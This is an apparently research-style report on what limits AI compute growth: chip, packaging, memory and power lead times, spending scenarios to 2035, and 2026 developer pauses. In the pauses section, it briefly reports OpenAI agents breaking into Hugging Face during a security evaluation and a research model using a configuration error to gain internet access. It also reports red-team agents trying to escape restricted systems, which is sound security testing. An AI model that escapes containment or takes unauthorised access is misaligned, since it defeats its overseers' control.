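A developer with enough money still has to wait for other companies to make the chips, build the data centres and connect the power. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that these waits would slow the growth of AI compute even if investors could pay for much more of it.

### Why larger projects take longer

Nobody knows what a vastly larger cluster would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Edelman and Ho expected them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting models reach customers, look at the returns and then decide on the next one. Each wait is longer than the last, because larger projects depend on things that take longer to build:

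| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
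| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times rise by 4–5 years between $30 million and $300 billion, or about one year for each tenfold increase. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If this grew 2.2x a year, as Edelman and Ho assumed, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Longer lead times would push that back to about 2035. The delay is five years, even though $15 billion and $1 trillion are less than two tenfold increases apart, because the extra waits accumulate.

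Edelman and Ho thought the effect could plausibly be half as large. Investors might not need to wait for sales if benchmarks better predicted a model's revenue, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Some builders are also much faster than average. xAI was told that its first Colossus cluster would take 24 months, but built it in 122 days, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. It then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

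### What has happened since

Developers' spending has so far grown faster over time. The 2.2x figure came from OpenAI's compute spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025. By late 2026 OpenAI's spending was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. At those rates a tenfold increase takes 1.7 to 2.1 years, about the time it takes to build one large data centre. Developers therefore have no time to finish a data centre, sell the models and study the returns before ordering the next one.

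Investors must therefore be paying for the next step before they have seen the results of the last one. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments is the clearest example. Investment still happens in stages, though the stages overlap. Lenders release money as racks arrive, and large sites open one building at a time. This also fits Epoch AI's finding that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

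Developers can also avoid the wait by renting capacity that someone else ordered years earlier, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. The world as a whole can't do this, so total supply is a better test of the argument. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter is now growing 2.5x a year (doubling every nine months), down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Longer lead times would produce a slowdown like the one since 2023, but so would the end of a one-off surge like the one after ChatGPT. Edelman and Ho were too pessimistic about the leading developers, at least while those developers can take a larger share of the world's compute, but they may still be right about the industry as a whole.

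### The largest sites

Until mid-2026 the largest sites kept up with the seven-month doubling in computing power. The dates below come from Epoch AI, and the last column extends its trend:

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | Seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| New Carlisle | June 2025 | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| New Carlisle | March 2026 | 690,000 | 630,000 |
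| Colossus 2 | July 2026 (projected in June) | 1.1 million | 870,000 |
| Goodnight, Texas | October 2027 (planned) | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 (planned) | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |

The power capacity of the largest data centre is set to grow more slowly than it has recently, based on planned sites. The record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November 2026 New Carlisle held the record with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, and the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At that rate, the record would take about 16 months to double. These estimates are rough, and the list includes only sites where construction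 has begun, so a site started later could still exceed the planned capacity if it were built quickly.

Large sites have taken between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In it, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass one gigawatt in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and OpenAI's Abilene site in July. Judging by the chips later installed at each, New Carlisle got there around March, Colossus 2 around July and Abilene by about November. These delays of two to five months are much shorter than those Edelman and Ho had in mind. Edelman and Ho also expected Meta's Hyperion not to exceed 1.5 gigawatts until late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects 1.6 gigawatts in 2028.

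Most of the remaining time is hard to cut. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working building, for wiring, racks and networks. But according to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave used to take about three months to start earning money from chips after receiving them, and cut that to a few weeks during 2025.

### Wafers and packaging

TSMC says demand for AI chips still far exceeds what it can supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity, though Amazon has recently secured more than it had.

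TSMC has responded by investing more. In January it planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. By October the plan was $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, and UBS's is $90 billion, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). That would be a rise of 20–45%, less than the 58% that Goldman Sachs expects for hyperscalers. A chipmaker has good reason to be more careful than its customers, because it would be left with the factories if orders stopped.

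张 counts nearly 25 TSMC construction projects. They include an extra 3-nanometre factory in Tainan that should start mass production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after TSMC announced it. Its second Arizona factory should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned but almost five years after its announcement. The 4–5 years in Edelman and Ho's table therefore looks right for a new location but too long for a site where TSMC already has land, staff and suppliers.

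TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to join finished dies to memory in a single package. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Packaging is quicker to expand than chipmaking, but new tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027.

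The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need TSMC to package an average of 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises steadily from 106,000 to 227,000 over the year, it will average about 167,000, so the shortage would continue until roughly the second half. Other companies are taking some of the overflow. ASE could handle 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000, mostly for server processors. Amazon plans to use Intel's rival packaging process for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a TPU in 2028.

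If TSMC meets its target, packaging capacity will grow 2.1x. Computing power per packaged wafer would then need to rise only 17% for new compute to keep growing 2.5x a year. Packaging is therefore unlikely to slow growth much in 2027 unless tools arrive late. Testing could still cause delays, because a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

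### Memory

High-bandwidth memory, already the most expensive component of an AI chip, may stay scarce for longer. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities, and it uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Making more of it leaves less capacity for the memory in servers, laptops and phones. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type of ordinary memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

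All three companies are building new factories. In late 2025 SK Hynix was starting up one in Cheongju and planned to open another in Yongin in 2027. Micron expected the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027, and Samsung aimed to open its next large factory in 2028. A factory usually needs several more quarters to reach full output, which supports Alderson's expectation that relief will come in 2028. Memory makers lost a lot of money in 2023 after expanding too much, so they may again build less than AI companies would like.

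### Power

The chips also need data centres with enough power to run them. DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end AI chips to ship in 2027. A GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and most other chips need less. At an average of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the chips shipped in 2027 would need 39 gigawatts. The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are due to have a combined 9.1 gigawatts for computing equipment by 2028, so most of the new chips will have to go into hundreds of smaller sites.

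Connecting a data centre to the grid can take much longer than building it. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the largest new data centres there might wait up to seven years. The delay is often because the grid has no spare capacity during the few hours a year when demand peaks. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their use for about 0.25% of the time. Data centres could do this with batteries or by pausing some work, but a utility has to trust that they will.

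Many developers generate their own power instead, usually from gas. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most large gas turbines, and all three are expanding. GE Vernova said in December 2025 that it had sold out through 2028. It planned to raise output to 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026 and 24 gigawatts by 2028, while Mitsubishi planned to double its capacity within two years. A large turbine ordered today will still probably arrive around 2030. Smaller turbines, gas engines and fuel cells arrive sooner but cost more to run.

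Developers can easily afford the higher electricity cost. A one-gigawatt site full of GB200s has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, which would bring in roughly $25 billion a year, or $2 billion a month, at the March 2026 rental price. Doubling the electricity bill would add $0.6 billion a year, so the income from opening one month earlier would cover the increase for more than three years.

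Transformers are harder to do without, because even a site with its own generators needs them. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and several South Korean companies are building or enlarging factories in the United States. Hitachi's largest, in Virginia, should open in 2028. Until then, smaller developers and ordinary utilities will wait longer than big buyers, which can reserve factory slots years ahead.

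### Local opposition

Residents object to data centres because of noise, water use, gas turbines and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, found that opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of US projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the next three months. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project linked to Amazon.

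These totals overstate the lost capacity, because a company that loses one site usually looks for another. But the move takes time, and the best sites have spare grid capacity that is hard to find elsewhere. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity that its data centres wouldn't raise residents' bills. That deals with one complaint at little cost, since electricity is a small part of a site's budget. Spending more does less to address noise or the loss of farmland. Emergency powers to speed up construction would mostly remove federal obstacles, but towns and counties make many of these decisions.

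### How a 2024 forecast has held up

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether frontier training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, and estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
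| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The last limit exists because training takes many steps that have to happen in order, so adding chips eventually stops making a run faster.

The study forecast campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the first passed one gigawatt in 2026. It identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the tightest parts of chip production, and they still are. Its compute forecast remains within reach, since growth of 4x a year from Grok 4 would lead to a training run of the forecast size in late 2029.

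The study projected that power would become the first limit, ahead of chips. So far chips have been at least as scarce, partly because developers found ways to get power without waiting for the grid. Power could still become the tighter limit. If new compute grows 2.5x a year and chips become 1.4x more energy-efficient, the power needed for each year's new chips grows 1.8x a year. The study's central estimate had US power capacity for AI growing only 1.47x a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030. The study described its assumptions as conservative, and actual growth has been faster. But over four years, demand growing 1.8x a year would increase more than tenfold, while supply growing 1.47x a year would increase less than fivefold.

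### Paying more for the same compute

As chip rents showed in 2026, a shortage can push spending above the baseline projections without adding any compute.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4x. The demand figure is very uncertain, but a gap of that size can close only if prices rise or customers switch to smaller models. Epoch AI expected both: frontier models would become more expensive, and everyday users would use smaller, cheaper ones.

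Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is considering raising packaging prices by up to 20% and advanced wafer prices by 5–10% in 2027, with some customers paying up to 25% more for capacity beyond their allocation. TSMC hasn't confirmed this. These increases would have little effect on what buyers pay for finished chips. Logic dies account for 13% of component costs and packaging for at most 24%, so component costs would rise by about 6%. Components make up roughly a quarter of what buyers pay, so the price of a chip would rise by less than 2%. Memory prices and the margins of whoever owns scarce chips have a much larger effect.

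Spending also runs ahead of compute because companies pay for some things early. Axios points out that part of the hyperscalers' capex goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity. Suppose a company buys the building and electrical works for a one-gigawatt site, at $14 billion, a year before it buys the servers, at $24 billion. If it builds 1.7x as much capacity each year, its annual capex will be about 26% higher than the full cost of the sites it opens that year. If it stopped expanding, this gap would disappear, and capex would fall before new compute did.

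### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites combine their changes so the copies stay identical.

The amount of data that data centres exchange during training depends mainly on the size of the model. A model with two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) produces about 32 terabits of changes per step in 16-bit format. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits a second between data centres, and the slowest of these would carry 32 terabits in 8 milliseconds. Light takes another 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre. Steps in large runs usually take several seconds, so distance adds little time if a developer builds such links. Newer methods combine the changes only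 once every few hundred steps, which needs far less bandwidth but may produce a slightly worse model. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across data centres, because most of the work consists of separate attempts at tasks.

Google probably trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Epoch AI projected in June that together they would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That is slightly more than Colossus 2, the largest single site.

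The largest training runs will probably have to be split across several sites by 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute that serves the power industry, projected in 2025 that each of these runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by then. If the supercomputer trend that Pilz and colleagues measured continues, it would lead to a single system with two million chips and $200 billion of hardware, needing 9 gigawatts of power. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site under construction, will need about 2.7 gigawatts including cooling. Two sites of that size could supply a 4-gigawatt run, but a 16-gigawatt run would need six.

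Spreading a run across several sites avoids the limits of any one local grid, but it still needs as many chips, turbines and transformers. A developer that wants six such sites for one run in 2030 will have to start building most of them by 2028, before it knows how well 2029 models will sell.

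## Spending paths to 2035 under each driver

A simple model of one developer's budget makes the drivers easier to compare. It is an illustration, not a forecast. The developer spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, as OpenAI plans to, and its compute each year follows from two numbers:

compute = yearly spending × compute per dollar

Compute per dollar grows 1.3x a year unless stated otherwise. US GDP is $31 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year in current dollars. The four paths are:

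- **Baseline:** spending doubles every year until 2028, then grows 1.2x a year.
- **Revenue-led:** AI revenue keeps spending doubling until 2030, and it then grows 1.3x a year.
- **Government-led:** spending follows the baseline, but in 2029 the government pools the leading developers' chips, which gives one project four times as much compute.
- **Hardware-led:** spending follows the baseline, but compute per dollar grows 1.5x a year.

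The percentages below are shares of US GDP, and compute is a multiple of the 2026 level.

| Path | Spending, 2028 | Spending, 2030 | Spending, 2035 | Compute, 2028 | Compute, 2030 | Compute, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $200 billion (0.6%) | $288 billion (0.8%) | $717 billion (1.5%) | 6.8x | 16x | 152x |
| Revenue-led | $200 billion (0.6%) | $800 billion (2.1%) | $2,970 billion (6.2%) | 6.8x | 46x | 630x |
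| Government-led | $200 billion (0.6%) | $288 billion (0.8%) | $717 billion (1.5%) | 6.8x | 66x | 608x |
| Hardware-led | $200 billion (0.6%) | $288 billion (0.8%) | $717 billion (1.5%) | 9.0x | 29x | 551x |

The baseline totals $878 billion from 2026 through 2030, which is close to OpenAI's own plan. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised its planned compute bill by more than 40% between February and July, to $856 billion. The doubling in 2027 also looks realistic. OpenAI expects $105 billion of revenue that year and plans to burn another $40 billion of cash, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Its total spending would therefore be roughly $145 billion, and $100 billion for compute would be 69% of that, about the same share as at Anthropic in 2025.

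### Why each path ends about four times higher

The revenue-led path gains most of its lead in two years, 2029 and 2030, when spending doubles instead of growing 1.2x. Slightly faster growth over the next five years adds the rest:

revenue-led ÷ baseline = (2 / 1.2)² × (1.3 / 1.2)⁵ = 2.8 × 1.5 = 4.1

Better hardware works more slowly but for all nine years:

hardware-led ÷ baseline = (1.5 / 1.3)⁹ = 3.6

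The government-led path ends exactly four times higher because that is the size of the assumed pooling. The three results are similar only because of the chosen inputs, and fairly small changes would separate them:

| Path | Changed input | Compute in 2035, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-led | Doubling ends in 2029 | 2.7x |
| Revenue-led | Doubling ends in 2031 | 6.4x |
| Revenue-led | Spending grows 1.2x a year after 2030 | 2.8x |
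| Revenue-led | Spending grows 1.5x a year after 2030 | 8.5x |
| Government-led | Pooling multiplies compute by 3.5 | 3.5x |
| Government-led | Pooling multiplies compute by 5 | 5x |
| Hardware-led | Compute per dollar grows 1.4x a year | 1.9x |
| Hardware-led | Compute per dollar grows 1.6x a year | 6.5x |

The growth rates matter most because they compound. The hardware-led path is also the least likely of the three. Even the fast case for hardware, which has about a one-in-four chance, slows to 1.3x a year after 2030. That would leave the developer with 1.8 times the baseline's compute in 2035 instead of 3.6 times.

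On the revenue-led path, the developer would need revenue of $5.1 trillion a year in 2035 if it kept Anthropic's 42% margin after compute. That is nearly half of what the whole industry earns in the high case for automated work. The path would also need a lot of power. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, $50 billion pays for about 6 gigawatts, in line with outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. At the same rate, $800 billion in 2030 would pay for 94 gigawatts, about as much as forecasters in 2025 expected all AI worldwide to use in 2030.

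The government-led path costs less in the table only because the table leaves out what other companies pay for the pooled chips. With their share included, the project would cost $1.15 trillion in 2030 and $2.87 trillion in 2035, or 6% of GDP, almost as much as the revenue-led path. If nobody replaced the pooled chips as they aged, they would add only about a third to the developer's own compute by 2034. Pooling can therefore bring compute forward by a few years, but maintaining that compute requires continued spending.

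### How the drivers affect one another

In the hardware-led path, the effect of cheaper compute on spending would depend on the price elasticity of demand for compute. At an elasticity of 1.5, spending in 2035 rises to $1.36 trillion, and the developer ends with 6.9 times the baseline's compute. At an elasticity of 0.7, spending is 32% below the baseline, and the developer ends with 2.5 times the baseline's compute.

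Recent prices fit the higher figure, though the same caveat about better models applies. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May while usage climbed, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). After such a fall, usage has to grow about 2.5-fold to keep revenue level, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue rose over those months.

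A state project, by contrast, can reduce private revenue because it needs the same chips. Buying the extra compute in 2029 instead of pooling it would cost the government $720 billion that year, or 2% of GDP, 2.5 times NASA's share at the peak of Apollo. At Anthropic's latest ratio of revenue to compute, a developer would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue for each $1 billion of compute it lost to the state.

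Pooling also achieves less after a long private boom. If the largest developer has 28% of the compute that a government can pool, pooling multiplies that developer's compute by about 3.5. If its share has already grown to 50%, pooling only doubles its compute. Multiplying the gains from the revenue-led and government-led paths would therefore overstate their combined effect.

Revenue growth and better hardware combine better. If spending follows the revenue-led path while compute per dollar grows 1.5x a year, the developer has 81 times its 2026 compute in 2030 and about 2,280 times in 2035, or 15 times the baseline. But this requires its compute to grow 3x a year until 2030. If the industry's capex keeps growing 1.7x a year, the supply of new compute grows only 1.7 × 1.5 = 2.55x a year. A developer that could not increase its share of that supply would have 42 times its 2026 compute in 2030,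 because higher prices would nearly halve what its money could buy.

Prices can also fall quickly when supply catches up. On the November call, Kress said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, were paying up to twice their original rate. Two weeks later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. An executive at an inference company said multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

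财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) attributes a reported fall of up to 40% in Nvidia chip rental prices to a new US export order that left more chips in the American market, more expensive financing, and delays in building data centres. Elon Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut its prices for small clusters but said large training clusters were still getting more expensive. Broader price data show a smaller fall, with hourly rents for Nvidia's B200 down 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

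If multiyear rents stayed 30–40% lower, a developer could rent 1.4 to 1.7 times as much compute for the same money, more than a normal year of hardware progress brings. Chip owners would earn less and probably order fewer new chips, so some of the gain would disappear within a few years.

### If revenue stalls in 2028

In this path the developer earns $200 billion in 2028, exactly enough to pay for its compute, and its revenue then stops growing. If it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic does, it has already placed its orders for 2029. Those orders come to $400 billion if it expected spending to double again.

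Anthropic cannot cancel most of its compute commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier version of the company's prospectus, which listed at least $518 billion of planned spending. Anthropic had to pay about 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

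If 80% of the $400 billion is fixed, the developer's spending rises to $320 billion in 2029 and stays there until its leases run out. By 2035 it is back at $200 billion.

| Path | Spending, 2030 | Compute, 2030 | Spending, 2035 | Compute, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $288 billion | 16x | $717 billion | 152x |
| Revenue stalls in 2028 | $320 billion | 14x | $200 billion | 42x |

For two years after the stall, the developer spends more on compute than in the baseline, so compute spending would be a poor early warning of a stall. In 2035 the developer has 3.6 times less compute than in the baseline, which makes a stall about as important as any of the drivers above.

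Even the 2030 figures may be too high. The developer is short by $120 billion a year before it pays any salaries. A reserve like Anthropic's $264 billion would cover that shortfall for just over two years. After that, the developer would have to renegotiate its leases, rent out capacity at a loss or default, and companies that had guaranteed its leases would have to pay. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, of which as much as $105 billion is for one Ohio campus where OpenAI plans to lease space, according to Observer.

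Investors already seem somewhat more cautious about OpenAI. The company is seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an initial target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

All these paths assume that developers want to grow as fast as their money allows. In 2026 some of them deliberately slowed their training.

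In July, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI says it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

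On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, the four largest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

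Anthropic's pause is longer but covers less. On 30 November the company disclosed that it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights. Smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the improvements are not good enough by January, Anthropic intends to wait longer.

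By early December, OpenAI was training again and Anthropic's delay had a planned end. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

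### Did the pauses reduce spending?

OpenAI's total spending rose despite the pauses. It accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026, and the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash that year, roughly 80% more than an earlier figure, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). At $50 billion a year, 11 days of compute cost about $1.5 billion. OpenAI would have owed most of that anyway, because it still has to pay for cloud contracts and leases when a training run stops.

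Some of the compute went to security work. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. During the September pause in training, OpenAI also stopped internal inference on its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The idle chips could have served customers instead, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its compute use.

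Anthropic's delay is harder to judge because it began in November and the company's latest published accounts end in September. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when a training run was due to start or when it does. Tech Trenches also notes that the prospectus had already mentioned the delay in October and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November. The objection about verification is fair, but the company's compute bill is one of the few things outsiders can check. So far, the evidence suggests that short pauses change how developers use their compute but have little effect on what they pay for it.

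A long or repeated delay could reduce spending much more. Suppose developers had to wait three months in every cycle, so that each year's growth in spending took 15 months. In the revenue-led path, spending would reach about $460 billion in 2030 instead of $800 billion, and $1.3 trillion in 2035 instead of $3.0 trillion. But Amodei's proposed wait would not stop anyone from buying chips or serving customers, so its effect would probably be smaller.

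The effect on spending depends on the type of rule. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute from rules that make developers hold back finished models. A limit on compute would lower spending directly. Holding back models would delay the revenue that pays for training without reducing training costs.

Some critics want much more than either company has done. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. A slowdown that long would invalidate every path above, including the baseline, but developers would still owe money on leases already signed.

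### Signs to watch

The thresholds below come from the model where possible. The rest are judgements about how large a change would have to be to matter. Spending needs to be read together with rents. If both rise, part of the extra money is going to higher prices caused by scarcity. If spending rises while rents fall, compute is growing faster than the budget.

| Path | Sign | Threshold | Date |
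|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Hyperscalers' capex plans for 2028 | Less than 1.3x their 2027 capex | February 2028 |
| Baseline | TSMC's capex plan for 2028 | At most 1.2x its 2027 capex | January 2028 |
| Revenue-led | Largest developer's revenue run rate | $200 billion, then $400 billion | Mid-2028, then mid-2029 |
| Revenue-led | Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute | At least $1.70 in every quarter | Through 2027 |
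| Revenue-led | Power capacity under construction for one developer | 60 gigawatts | End of 2028 |
| Government-led | US appropriation for AI chips | At least $20 billion in one fiscal year | October 2027 |
| Government-led | A top priority rating for AI chips, or a law that pools companies' compute | In force | End of 2028 |
| Hardware-led | 8-bit compute per dollar, including servers | 2.25x its late-2026 level, against 1.7x in the baseline | End of 2028 |
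| Hardware-led | Nvidia's gross margin, 74.8% in its latest quarter | Below 65% | End of 2027 |
| Hardware-led | Memory's share of chip component costs | Below 50% | End of 2028 |
| Revenue stall | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate | Less than 1.5x a year earlier | Mid-2028 |
| Revenue stall | Multiyear rents for Blackwell chips | More than 40% below October 2026 | October 2027 |
| Revenue stall | Nvidia's or Broadcom's payments on guarantees | Any large payment; Nvidia had made none by 25 October 2026 | End of 2029 |
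| Restraint | Anthropic's next pretraining run | Still not started | 31 March 2027 |
| Restraint | US law on waiting periods between models | At least 60 days | End of 2027 |
| Restraint | Anthropic's quarterly compute expense | Below the $9.8 billion of the third quarter of 2026 | Accounts for the first quarter of 2027 |
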